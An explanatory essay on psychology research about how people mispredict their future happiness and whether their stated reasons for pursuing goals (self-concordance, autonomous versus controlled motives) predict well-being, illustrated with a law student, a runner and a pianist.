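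People in these studies mostly mispredicted how they would feel after bad events, but the law student is waiting for a good one. Supporters of the winning candidate were about as happy as they had expected. In a study of 571 students, those without a partner predicted an average happiness of 5.79 six months after starting a relationship, close to what students with partners reported. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted 3.89 two months after one, but students whose breakups were that recent reported 5.42. Across all three studies, the average effect size was about 0.4 for bad events but only 0.02 to 0.12 for good ones. The professors who got tenure were an exception, since they were less happy at first than their colleagues had expected to be.

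When the pianist says "I'd feel guilty if I stopped", she is also predicting how she would react to a bad event. She may be right that she would feel guilty but wrong about how long the guilt would last. These participants seem to have made the same mistake about losing a partner or a job. None of these studies covered guilt, and guilt over a broken promise may not fade as easily as disappointment over an election. But her friend has some reason to suggest that she stop for a month and see how she feels.

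### Why forecasts go wrong

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes. One is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after their team wins an important game but neglect other things that will soon occupy them, such as deadlines at work. In an earlier study, fans made less extreme predictions if they first wrote out in detail how they would spend the days after the game.

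*Immune Neglect* explains why people mispredict their feelings about bad events in particular. After a bad event, people find ways to feel better about it, such as deciding that a lost job was never right for them or that a partner who left was hard to live with. Gilbert and colleagues call this the psychological immune system. They argue that it works best when people don't notice it, so people fail to allow for it when they predict how they will feel. The study of Texas voters hints at this process. A month after the election, those who had voted against the winner rated him more highly than before, although he hadn't yet taken office and couldn't have done anything to earn it.

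This explanation doesn't apply to the student's forecast, because people don't need to make the best of success, but other causes on the list do. He may be imagining the wrong thing, such as a dramatic day in court, though most of the work will be reading documents. He may have picked up a false theory, such as that a well-paid profession makes people happy. He may start from how he will feel on the day he qualifies and adjust too little for the years that follow. Or he may believe the forecast because believing it is pleasant and helps him persist with contract law. In that last case, he is unlikely to examine the forecast closely, because it is useful to him even if it is false.

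Focalism seems a smaller danger for him than for a football fan. A match lasts an afternoon, but a job fills most of the week, so he will often be thinking about law. He should worry more about whether he has pictured the job correctly.

### How the question may inflate the error

Critics of this research argue that people may be answering different questions when they predict their happiness and when they later report it. Suppose a researcher asks people to imagine that their candidate has won an election and then asks, "In general, how happy will you feel?" People may think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about the victory. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they are in general and doesn't mention the victory. If people understood the first question that way, there was little reason to expect their predictions to match their later reports.

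In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) asked 394 American students to predict how happy they would be if Barack Obama won the 2008 election, then asked how happy they were after he won. When asked about their happiness in general, supporters of both candidates reported weaker feelings than they had predicted. When asked how happy they were about Obama's election, John McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the question about the election and 0.30 for the general one.

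In a second study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general forecasting question said they had taken it to be about the election. In a third study, on exam grades, the researchers clarified the general question for some students by first asking separately how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who got lower grades than they expected, the average error on a nine-point scale was 0.63 points for those asked the extra questions and 1.94 points for the rest. So the wording seems to account for about two-thirds of the error in that case, but a real error remains.

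Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their feelings by a large 0.80 standard deviations when the later question was general and came after a delay. The average error was 0.37 standard deviations when the question named the event and came after a delay, and almost exactly zero when it named the event and came immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis had missed many studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified and miscoded others, and averaged together conditions meant to have opposite effects. Levine's team maintains that the pattern holds when the studies are recoded as the critics wanted. An outsider can't easily judge the coding, but the election and exam studies don't depend on it, because they changed the question and kept the event the same.

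Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 1998. They argued that if people expect to feel miserable in general because they don't realize how rarely they will think about a defeat, that is a failure of foresight and not an effect of the question's wording. This is right about people who understood the question, but it doesn't apply to those who thought they were answering a different one, and there seem to have been many of them.

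The general question is the one that matters for the law student. He will probably be pleased to be a lawyer whenever he thinks about it, and Levine and colleagues give him good reason to predict this. But "I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer" sounds like a claim about his life as a whole, and he will spend most of that life thinking about other things, such as individual cases and what to have for lunch. He may have confused being pleased about his career with being happy in general. His friend could find out by asking how he expects to feel on an ordinary Tuesday afternoon.

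More recent work has kept the original finding but narrowed it. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (2024) describes evidence of exaggerated forecasts among students, voters, professors, sports fans and medical patients, and *The hedonic expectancy gap* says that recent syntheses confirm that people mispredict their feelings, though researchers measure the error in different ways. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) calls it too simple to say that people generally get the intensity of their feelings wrong, since some studies find accurate forecasts and others find underestimates. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) points out that several existing studies concern specific, often rare events, such as election results. A legal career consists mainly of ordinary days, so even a precise estimate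 of how much people exaggerate the effect of an election on their feelings would be an uncertain guide to the student's error.

### Exaggerating a gain and choosing the wrong option

The student may overestimate how much happier law will make him, or he may wrongly predict that law will make him happier than the alternatives would. Most of the studies so far measured the first error, but the second usually matters more to someone choosing between pursuits.

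Suppose the student is also considering nursing. On a ten-point scale, he expects law to raise his happiness by 3 points and nursing by 1.5. Suppose too that he exaggerates every gain by the same factor, k, so that

forecast gain = k × actual gain.

If k is 3, law will actually bring him 1 point and nursing 0.5. He is badly wrong about both, but law is still the better choice. This holds for any positive k, because dividing both predictions by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. The ranking could change if he exaggerates one career more than the other, perhaps because he has seen many films about lawyers and has an aunt who is a nurse.

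| | Forecast gain | Actual gain if he exaggerates both threefold | Actual gain if he exaggerates law sixfold and nursing not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nursing | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, choosing law leaves him a full point less happy. His forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from what he says which case he is in.

Someone who exaggerates the benefits of every option to the same degree can still misjudge whether a gain is worth what he gives up for it. Suppose a student choosing between law and nursing would accept the debt and years of study that law requires for a gain of at least 2 points. He expects 3 and enrols in law school, but gains only 1. He was right to prefer law to nursing, but wrong to think it was worth the debt and years of study.

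There is limited evidence on whether people can correctly rank their options by how happy each would make them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes an analysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling of 16 studies with 1,074 participants. People's forecasts were more accurate when the analysis compared their positions within the group than when it compared average forecasts with average feelings. For example, people who expected to feel worse than others about failing a test tended to feel worse than others when they failed. Gosling suggests that a clinic could use such forecasts to work out which patients will need most support after a positive HIV test. However, the average correlation was only 0.28, and it concerns how different people rank on one event, so it doesn't show whether one person can tell if law or nursing would make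 them happier.

A study of student housing, published by Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert in 2003, comes closer to that question. A university assigned students to houses at random, and the students expected to be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones. A year later, those in the desirable houses were hardly happier than the rest. The researchers' explanation is that the students had concentrated on what differed between the houses, such as location, and had overlooked what didn't, such as having friends there. In terms of the example, k was so large that the ranking reflected almost no real difference in happiness. Someone comparing two careers could easily make the same mistake about salary and prestige, because those are the differences an outsider notices first.

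### What people expect from money, fame and image

*Extrinsic Value Orientation and Affective Forecasting* (Sheldon et al., 2010) provides some evidence that people overestimate the happiness from some goals more than from others. It compares goals concerning money, fame and image with goals concerning personal growth, close relationships and helping the community. In the first study, people who cared relatively more about money, fame and image were less happy than others, but believed that achieving such goals would make them happy.

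In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to pursue three goals of one kind or the other for four weeks. Again, those who cared most about money, fame and image expected the most from such goals. Yet even they were no better off for achieving them, whereas participants in general tended to become happier when they achieved goals of the other kind. A third study suggested that such people expected so much because they believed money, fame and image would make them feel free and capable.

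Four weeks isn't long enough to become rich or famous, so the study can't show that wealth and fame would have disappointed anybody. Similarly, a student who spends a month improving his appearance gets only a little of what he hoped for. Because the researchers assigned the goals, some participants may also have put little effort into goals they would never have chosen. Still, people expected most from the goals that delivered least, which is what we would expect if they exaggerated the benefits of some goals more than others. This gives the law student's friend a reason to ask what the student thinks will make him happy. If the student talks about the salary and how people will look at him, the friend should probably discount his forecast more than if he talks about arguing cases or helping tenants keep their homes.

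People may also overlook their own personality when they predict how happy something will make them. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) asked people how happy they would be after starting a romantic relationship. People who tend to be anxious about closeness were less happy in relationships than other people were, but their predictions were largely unrelated to this anxiety. They seem to have predicted how people in general would feel rather than how they themselves would. The law student may be making the same mistake if he dislikes conflict but expects to enjoy litigation.

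Other people's experience can help with the first of these mistakes, but it helps less with the second. In a 2009 speed-dating study by Gilbert and other colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy meeting a man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately, although most of the women expected the profile to be more useful. The law student could therefore ask a few young lawyers how they like the job. Their general impressions may be too rosy, like the cyclists', so he would do better to ask how they felt yesterday.

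## Do the reasons people give predict how well they fare?

The law student's friend could spend a long time checking the three conditions of accuracy, delivery and value one by one. Researchers can instead ask many people why they pursue their goals, measure how well those people are faring, and see whether those who give certain reasons fare better than the rest. If they do, those reasons are evidence of welfare even when nobody knows which of the conditions they meet.

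### Rating four kinds of reason

Most research of this kind comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They hold that people need to feel that they act freely (autonomy), are good at what they do (competence) and are close to others (relatedness).

The theory also sorts reasons into four kinds. *Goals, Congruence, and Positive Well-Being* (Sheldon and Kasser, 2001) illustrates three with a father who changes his baby's nappy. His reason is external if he does it only because his wife will scold him otherwise, introjected if he does it only because he would feel bad about himself if he didn't, and identified if he does it because he cares about the baby and believes in hygiene. The fourth kind, an intrinsic reason, is that the activity is enjoyable. Psychologists call intrinsic and identified reasons autonomous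 motives, and introjected and external ones controlled motives.

Participants usually begin by listing between 5 and 15 of their own goals, with little guidance about what to include. They then rate how far each kind of reason applies to each goal. World Database of Happiness' *Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)* gives the wording of a typical questionnaire, with ratings from 1 (not at all for this reason) to 9 (completely for this reason):

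- External: somebody else wants you to, or the situation demands it.
- Introjected: you would feel ashamed, guilty or anxious if you didn't.
- Identified: you really believe it's an important goal to have.
- Intrinsic: the fun and enjoyment it provides.

The researchers combine the four ratings into a score for self-concordance, which is the strength of the autonomous motives minus that of the controlled ones:

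self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external).

Suppose the runner rates her reasons for running 7 for enjoyment, 6 for importance, 3 for guilt and 2 for outside pressure. Her score is (7 + 6) − (3 + 2) = 8. If the law student rates his reasons for pursuing his degree 2, 5, 6 and 6 in the same order, perhaps because his father expects him to qualify, his score is (2 + 5) − (6 + 6) = −5. Scores can range from −16 to 16. The average in one sample of 169 American students was 3.89, so the law student would be unusually reluctant in pursuing his goal.

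A single score hides a good deal. Someone who gives every reason a 1 scores zero, and so does someone who gives every reason a 9, although the first person hardly cares about the goal and the second is torn. The choice of formula matters too. *The Moderating Role of Autonomous Motivation* counts intrinsic and external reasons twice:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external.

Suppose the pianist rates enjoyment 2, importance 7, guilt 7 and outside pressure 1, while a man retraining as an accountant rates them 3, 7, 2 and 5. He scores 3 to her 1 by the first formula, but 1 to her 2 by the second. Which of them has the more self-concordant goal therefore depends on whether outside pressure counts as a worse sign than guilt.

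None of the four items matches what the law student said. Someone who says "I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer" might rate importance highly, but he could equally want the rewards of the job. Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, group a student who wants a degree for the comfortable lifestyle it may bring with one whose parents are pressing him. We can therefore learn more from the questionnaire about the runner's and the pianist's kinds of answer than about the law student's.

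### Two groups of students

Andre Agassi's father made him play tennis from early childhood. Agassi wrote in his autobiography that he had absorbed his father's impatience and rage until he no longer needed his father to torture him. Sezer and colleagues tell the story because Agassi felt empty when he became the best player in the world, a goal he had pursued for a reason that was hardly his own.

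Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, proposed a general explanation of such cases. They argued that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and so are more likely to attain them. They also argued that attaining a self-concordant goal does a person more good, because pursuing it gives them more experiences of autonomy, competence and relatedness.

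In one of their studies, 169 students listed ten things they were typically trying to do. Those with more self-concordant goals were somewhat happier at the start of the semester (a correlation of 0.29) and still a little happier three months later (0.19). But once the researchers allowed for how happy the students had been at the start and how far they had attained their goals, self-concordance no longer predicted happiness by itself. It predicted only how much students gained from attaining their goals, and that effect was small.

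In the other group, 73 students each named three goals, and the correlation between self-concordance and happiness rose from 0.29 at the start to 0.39 three months later, according to the World Database of Happiness. Unlike in the first group, self-concordance predicted an increase in happiness, even after the same adjustments. With only 73 people, this difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. It still matters for the law student, who is years from qualifying. If the first group's results apply to him, his reasons would affect his happiness mainly once he succeeded, but if the second group's do, they would already be affecting it.

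Later studies haven't resolved this. Sezer and colleagues found only five studies that tested whether attaining a goal benefits people more when the goal is self-concordant, and two of those were by Sheldon and Elliot. Of the other three, one found the effect, but its model fit better without it. Another found no effect, and an unpublished one found the reverse.

### What 77 articles show together

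Sezer and colleagues combined 978 effect sizes from 118 studies, reported in 77 articles. Some studies used the difference score, but many kept autonomous and controlled motives apart, so the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Their pooled correlations include the following.

| | Self-concordance | Autonomous motives | Controlled motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
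| Satisfaction of psychological needs | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Well-being | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Ill-being, such as depression | Not pooled | −0.10 | 0.28 |

People who pursue goals because they enjoy them or believe in them tend to be better off. Controlled motives, such as guilt, are only weakly linked to low well-being but more clearly linked to ill-being. So if the pianist cites guilt, her friend has more reason to look for signs of strain than to conclude that she has little happiness in her life.

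Autonomous and controlled motives were almost uncorrelated across 76 effect sizes. A person who would feel guilty about stopping is therefore about as likely as anyone else to enjoy what she does. The pianist's friend can't infer from her guilt that she dislikes playing, so he has to ask her whether she enjoys it.

Controlled motives were also unrelated to progress. People who feel pressured to pursue a goal seem to get about as far as people who don't, but with more distress. Autonomous motives were associated with more progress. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, which combined 108 samples, reports a correlation of 0.43 between progress and well-being.

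Sezer and colleagues also report a much smaller figure, an indirect link of 0.09 between self-concordance and well-being, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that reasons hardly matter. But it covers just one route, on which self-concordance leads to effort, effort to progress, progress to satisfied needs, and satisfied needs to well-being. The strength of a route is roughly the product of its steps:

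0.42 × 0.75 × 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 0.10,

which is close to the published figure. The model also contains a shorter route, straight from self-concordance to satisfied needs and then to well-being, with a strength of about 0.46 × 0.70, or 0.32. If the model is right, most of the link between reasons and well-being doesn't depend on how far people get. The runner can benefit from running for reasons of her own even if her times never improve.

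These averages conceal large differences between studies. For every step in the models, more than 90 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies and not chance. Sezer and colleagues therefore also give prediction intervals, which are ranges where the true correlation in a new study would probably lie. Ten of the 17 intervals include zero. The one for autonomous motives and satisfied needs runs from −0.18 to 0.67, so among some groups of people, or for some kinds of goal, the link could be absent or slightly reversed. (The interval for controlled motives and frustrated needs runs from −0.62 to 0.26 and doesn't contain the estimate of 0.40, so its signs are presumably the wrong way round.)

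The participants were also mostly women, with an average age of about 23. *Psychological mediators of the relations between goal motives, physical activity and well-being* is closer to the runner's case because it looked at people's goals for physical activity. Those with stronger autonomous motives were more active and reported better mental well-being, while controlled motives were indirectly linked to worse well-being. This fits the general pattern, but people who feel well also find it easier to keep exercising.

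### Guilt, persistence and what people aim at

Controlled motives include the pianist's guilt as well as threats and salaries. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (Howard, Bureau and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 344 samples with 223,209 students, separates guilt from rewards and punishments. Students who studied out of interest tended to be more successful and to have higher well-being. Seeing personal value in studying was especially strongly linked to persistence. Guilt and worries about self-worth were also linked to persistence, but to ill-being as well. Motivation by rewards and punishments was linked to lower well-being, and not to persistence or performance.

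This makes the pianist's case look worse than the averages for controlled motives suggest. If guilt helps people persist, her years of nightly practice are weak evidence that she gets much out of playing. The effect of guilt on persistence might also explain why Sezer and colleagues found no link between controlled motives and progress, since averaging guilt with outside pressure may have hidden a small benefit from guilt. That is only a guess, because persistence at school isn't the same as progress towards a goal.

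Autonomous reasons also have a drawback. Sezer and colleagues cite evidence that people with strong autonomous motives find it harder to give up a goal that has become unattainable, although they are quicker to take up another one. A runner who loves running may keep training for a marathon long after her knees have made it impossible.

What a person aims at is a separate question from why she aims at it. Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, compared aims such as growth, relationships, giving to the community and health with aims such as wealth, fame and beauty. The more the second kind dominated a person's aims, the lower her well-being tended to be (r = −0.22) and the higher her ill-being (r = 0.23).

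These two classifications are easy to confuse, partly because psychologists use the word "intrinsic" in both. But a man can pursue wealth because he loves doing deals, or visit his sister only because his mother insists. In 2004 Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues argued that the aim and the motive independently affect how well people fare, so the law student's friend could usefully ask about both. The answer "I want to be rich, and my father would be ashamed of me otherwise" would be worrying for both its aim and its motive.

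Enjoying a particular activity is also different from seeking pleasure in general. *Distinct Associations of Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives with Well-Being* compared a general motive to seek pleasure with a general motive to live well in a fuller sense, for example by developing one's abilities. Pleasure-seeking correlated only 0.05 with life satisfaction and was associated with slightly more unpleasant emotion. The fuller motive correlated 0.16 with life satisfaction and 0.38 with pleasant emotion. The weak results for pleasure-seeking don't give a friend grounds to count "because I enjoy it" against the runner, since her enjoyment of running is little evidence of how much she cares about pleasure elsewhere in her life.

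### Do good reasons make people happy, or the reverse?

Sezer and colleagues say they can't infer causes from the studies they combined, most of which are correlational. A woman in a good mood may find her running more fun and also rate her life more highly, so the two ratings could be correlated even if her reasons for running had no effect on her welfare. The same person usually gives both ratings, sometimes in the same sitting, and the item about "fun and enjoyment" measures something very similar to what a happiness questionnaire measures.

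Circumstances could have the same effect. Athletes with supportive coaches, for instance, tend to have more autonomous motives, and a supportive coach probably makes an athlete happier in other ways too. Sezer and colleagues group such surroundings with helpful traits such as resilience. These advantages had a pooled correlation of 0.29 with autonomous motives and 0.32 with well-being, so they could explain part of the link between autonomous motives and well-being.

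Following people over time helps a little. In Sheldon and Elliot's smaller group, students with self-concordant goals became happier during the semester, which their mood on the first day can't easily explain. But the larger group showed no such direct effect. Sheldon and Kasser studied adults in Missouri aged 18 to 85. The older ones tended to be happier and cited guilt less and conviction more, and these differences in motive statistically accounted for part of the link between age and well-being. They took this as a sign that people come to see their goals as their own as they get older. That may be true, but people of 75 differ from people of 25 in many ways, such as whether they still work for someone else.

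Diary studies can compare each person with herself at different times. In *Why We Do What We Do Matters for How We Feel*, Sosin and Neubauer (2024) ran three such studies with 207, 717 and 703 German-speaking participants, who answered between one and four short questionnaires a day for three weeks. When a person's reasons were more autonomous than usual for her, her needs tended to be better satisfied, and when they were better satisfied she tended to feel better. A cheerful temperament can't explain this pattern, since it doesn't change from day to day. A good night's sleep still could, because it might improve both her mood and her view of her goals the next day.

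Sosin and Neubauer also compared each person's goals with one another. A friend who wants to know whether the pianist would be better off spending her evenings on something else needs this kind of comparison. The results varied slightly between the three studies but were broadly similar to the daily results.

Experiments could settle whether people's reasons affect how well they fare or the reverse, but reasons are hard to assign. A researcher can tell someone to take up running but can't make her do it for enjoyment. Of the more than 80 studies in the larger of the two analyses by Sezer and colleagues, only three concerned goals in an experimental setting. Researchers have changed people's reasons indirectly. Sheldon and Kasser describe an early finding that people who solve puzzles for a reward are less likely to return to them voluntarily. This shows that outside incentives can weaken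 enjoyment, but not that the puzzle-solvers' lives went any worse.

Other experiments change how people pursue a goal rather than their reasons for pursuing it. Sezer and colleagues describe one in which some participants learned to imagine the obstacles to a goal and plan how to deal with them. Among people with strong controlled motives, those who had this training made more progress on increasingly difficult but attainable goals. The law student could presumably use the technique to get through contract law, whether or not it made him happier.

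These studies mostly compare the well-being of people who run for enjoyment with that of people who run out of guilt. Even a convincing causal result would therefore not settle the friend's question, which is whether the runner is better off running than not running. Someone who runs out of guilt may be less happy than someone who loves it, yet healthier and calmer than she would be if she didn't run. The studies also measure well-being mainly by asking people how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. A hedonist would mostly accept these measures, but an objective-list theorist would want others too.

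### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.3 describes a group, but the friend is thinking about one runner. To apply it to her, suppose that both self-concordance and well-being follow the usual bell curve and that their joint distribution is what statisticians call bivariate normal. If her self-concordance is above the median, the probability that her well-being is also above the median is

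0.5 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. For r = 0.3 this comes to about 0.60.

The formula has a simple geometrical explanation. Let x be how far the runner's self-concordance lies above the average and y how far her well-being does, both in standard deviations. Then

y = rx + √(1 − r²)e,

where e stands for everything else that affects her well-being and is independent of x. If we plot x against e for a large number of people, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. People with above-median self-concordance fill half of it, or 180 degrees. Those among them who also have above-median well-being fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r. When r is 0.3 that angle is about 17.5 degrees, and 107.5 out of 180 is about 60 per cent.

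If the runner's friend knew nothing about her reasons and guessed that her well-being was above the median, he would have a 50 per cent chance of being right. Learning that her self-concordance is above the median raises this to 60 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. This is evidence, but he would still be wrong about four people in ten.

The other correlations give similar results. With the pooled correlation of 0.39 between self-concordance and well-being, someone with above-median self-concordance has a 63 per cent chance of above-median well-being. The correlation of 0.19 that Sheldon and Elliot found after three months gives 56 per cent. Someone with above-median controlled motives has a 46 per cent chance of above-median well-being, which is close to even, and a 59 per cent chance of above-median ill-being.

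An extreme answer is more informative than one just above the median. If the runner's self-concordance is two standard deviations above average, which puts her ahead of about 98 people in 100, a correlation of 0.3 implies a 74 per cent chance that her well-being is above the median. Her friend may therefore learn more from hearing that she can't imagine her life without running than from hearing that she quite likes it.

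The true figures could be higher or lower. Careless answers add noise, which makes any real link between reasons and well-being look weaker than it is, while a passing mood that affects both sets of answers makes the link look stronger. The friend also has less information than a researcher. Participants have to rate guilt and outside pressure even if they would never have mentioned them, but the runner mentions only enjoyment, so her friend has to guess her other three ratings.

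### When a false reason is still a good sign

None of these studies checked whether the reasons people gave were their actual motives. A stated reason can predict welfare even if it misdescribes the person's motive. Suppose again that the runner gets up only for her training partner's sake. When someone asks why she runs, she remembers how good she felt that morning and says "because I enjoy it". She is confabulating, but people who feel good while running are more likely to give this answer than people who don't, and feeling good while running is presumably good for her.

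If the runner had merely picked up her answer from other runners, her friend would still learn nothing from it. Some participants in these studies were probably wrong about their motives, but the correlations suggest that they weren't all repeating what anyone would say, and that their answers depended at least partly on how their own lives were going.

A confabulated reason can still mislead a friend who wants to help. Imagine a man who has sung in a choir for years, mainly because a neighbour gives him a lift. He used to say he loved the singing. This winter he has become depressed, little gives him pleasure, and he says he goes because he would feel bad letting people down. His friend would be right to take the new answer as a sign that he is doing badly. But if the friend also took it to explain why, and urged him to leave the choir, the man might lose his one evening a week with other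 people, and his depression would still need treatment.

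## Does asking for reasons, or aiming at happiness, change the evidence?

Asking someone why she likes something can change how much she likes it, at least for a while. When the runner's friend asks why she runs, her answer may describe an attitude she didn't have until he asked. Her reason can also affect what she gets from running, because people who set out to be happy sometimes end up less happy than people who don't.

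### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report that the ratings of students who gave reasons for liking or disliking the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

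AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much* describes a second study, in which 243 students considered nine psychology courses and the experts were students who had already taken them. One group read about the courses, another also wrote down reasons for and against taking each one, and a third rated how every piece of information affected their wish to take the course. The second and third groups were less likely than the first to register for the courses that the experts had rated highly, and the third group chose worst. Wilson and Schooler think that weighing so many details made the courses seem more alike.

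Disagreeing with experts isn't obviously bad for anyone. If a student likes a runny jam that professional tasters despise, she should probably buy it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues recognized this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) and measured whether people were happy with their choice weeks later, which is closer to welfare.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters, a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and could take one home. Of the women who had written about their reasons, 14 (64 per cent) chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 20 (95 per cent) of the others.

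About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of them by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining their answers, with an average of about zero, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Yet on the day of the experiment, the two groups had liked their chosen posters about equally.

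### How an explanation can replace a preference

Wilson and colleagues think that people cite whatever reasons are easiest to put into words. A woman may like a Monet immediately, but when she tries to explain why, she may notice mainly that some of the colours are dull and that a haystack is a boring subject. She then likes it less, in line with those reasons. After the poster has been on her wall for a few weeks, she no longer thinks about them, and her usual taste returns. This is more than confabulation, because the false explanation changes what she does.

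The women's written reasons fit this account. About twice as many were for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons strongly preferred the paintings. The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings. But that correlation would be just as high if people were accurately explaining what they already felt, so the difference between the two groups' choices is better evidence.

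Newell and Shanks suggest that the students who tasted jam may have tried to make their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to compare the two. The women in the poster study had less cause to do this. The experimenter told them that she wouldn't collect their reasons, and she dropped the pages in a bin before they rated anything. (The researchers evidently retrieved them later.) The women also put their ratings in a covered box and chose a poster alone.

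Women who analysed their reasons and took a painting anyway were less satisfied (−0.10) than the other women who took paintings (0.23). This fits less well with the theory that analysing reasons does harm by leading people to choose the wrong poster. If that were how it did harm, these women should have been as satisfied as anyone else. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the women sorted themselves into these groups and some were tiny. The difference may be due to chance, or thinking about reasons may also spoil a choice in some other way.

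The effect of analysing reasons seemed to depend on knowledge. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who analysed their reasons scored −0.54 for satisfaction and those who did not scored 0.21. Among women who had taken more, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. Wilson and colleagues argue that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs about a subject, so whichever beliefs come to mind will suggest much the same attitude. They also expect analysing reasons to cause little trouble with something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and most of them are true.

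This should reassure the runner's friend, because the runner knows running well and he is asking her for a sentence, not half a page on each of five options. The law student knows much less about legal work. If he has to justify choosing law over nursing, he will find salary and status easier to put into words than feeling at home on a hospital ward. He could talk himself into law and regret it only after he stops giving reasons for it.

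*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* points out that a poster's only use is to please its owner, so her immediate feeling is a good guide to which one to take. A career has to do much more than please at first sight. The student can't judge from his immediate feelings how much debt he will have, so he needs to deliberate about that.

### How well the finding has held up

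In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict the results of tournament games. Those who first analysed their reasons picked fewer winners. This supports the general finding but casts doubt on the idea that knowledge protects people from this effect, since these fans presumably knew a good deal about basketball.

A 2006 poster study by Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden gives less support. According to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), people who chose a poster immediately were no more satisfied with it than people who had consciously thought about their choice. People who had been distracted before choosing were happier with their posters. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) took results like this to mean that people can delegate a difficult choice to unconscious thought.

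That theory has held up poorly in later tests. *On making the right choice*, a meta-analysis and large replication attempt, found no reliable evidence that a few minutes of distraction lead to better decisions than deliberation does. Newell and Shanks report that about 60 per cent of the nearly 400 participants chose the best option, whichever way they had to think. Wilson and Schooler never claimed that distraction helps, so this doesn't refute them. But their jam study and the poster study were about as small as many of the experiments that failed to replicate, and neither seems to have had a large direct replication.

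There is also evidence that reflection can help. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study in which people first worked through 30 realistic product profiles, or a structured exercise about product features, and then explained their preferences in an email to a friend. Either task made their stated preferences better predictors of which products they would consider a week later. They had made concrete judgements before explaining their preferences, whereas the women in the poster study explained first.

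The safest conclusion is that analysing their reasons can mislead people when they are choosing something unfamiliar mainly for how it will make them feel. Nobody has shown that someone who has run for ten years would like running less after a friend casually asked why they do it.

### When a counsellor draws out the reasons

Some counsellors ask for reasons because doing so might change people. In the 1980s, the psychologist William Miller began to develop motivational interviewing, at first for problem drinkers, and later worked on it with Stephen Rollnick. They observed that if a counsellor lists reasons to stop drinking, an ambivalent client tends to reply with reasons to carry on. So the counsellor instead asks what worries the client about his drinking, or how he would like his life to be different, and repeats back the most promising parts of his answers. Practitioners call statements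 in favour of change "change talk" and statements against it "sustain talk".

The method relies partly on Daryl Bem's idea that people infer their own attitudes from what they hear themselves say. A client who has spent half an hour explaining why he should drink less may come to believe it. This resembles what Wilson and colleagues think happened with the posters, except that the counsellor hopes the new attitude will last.

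Molly Magill and colleagues combined the studies of whether such statements predict what clients do. In their 2014 meta-analysis, the amount of change talk had a correlation of only 0.06 with better outcomes, which could easily be chance. More sustain talk predicted worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.24). A larger analysis in 2018 again found that only sustain talk predicted outcomes by itself, but clients whose talk leaned more towards change reduced their drinking and other risky behaviour somewhat more (a correlation of 0.16). By the formula for bell-shaped distributions given earlier, a client whose talk leans towards change more than the median client's has about a 55 per cent chance of an above-median outcome.

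Sustain talk may be more informative because the counsellor isn't asking for it. A client who says he wants to cut down may be going along with the counsellor. But if he keeps saying that his evenings would be empty without a drink, even when the counsellor is encouraging him to say the opposite, he probably means it.

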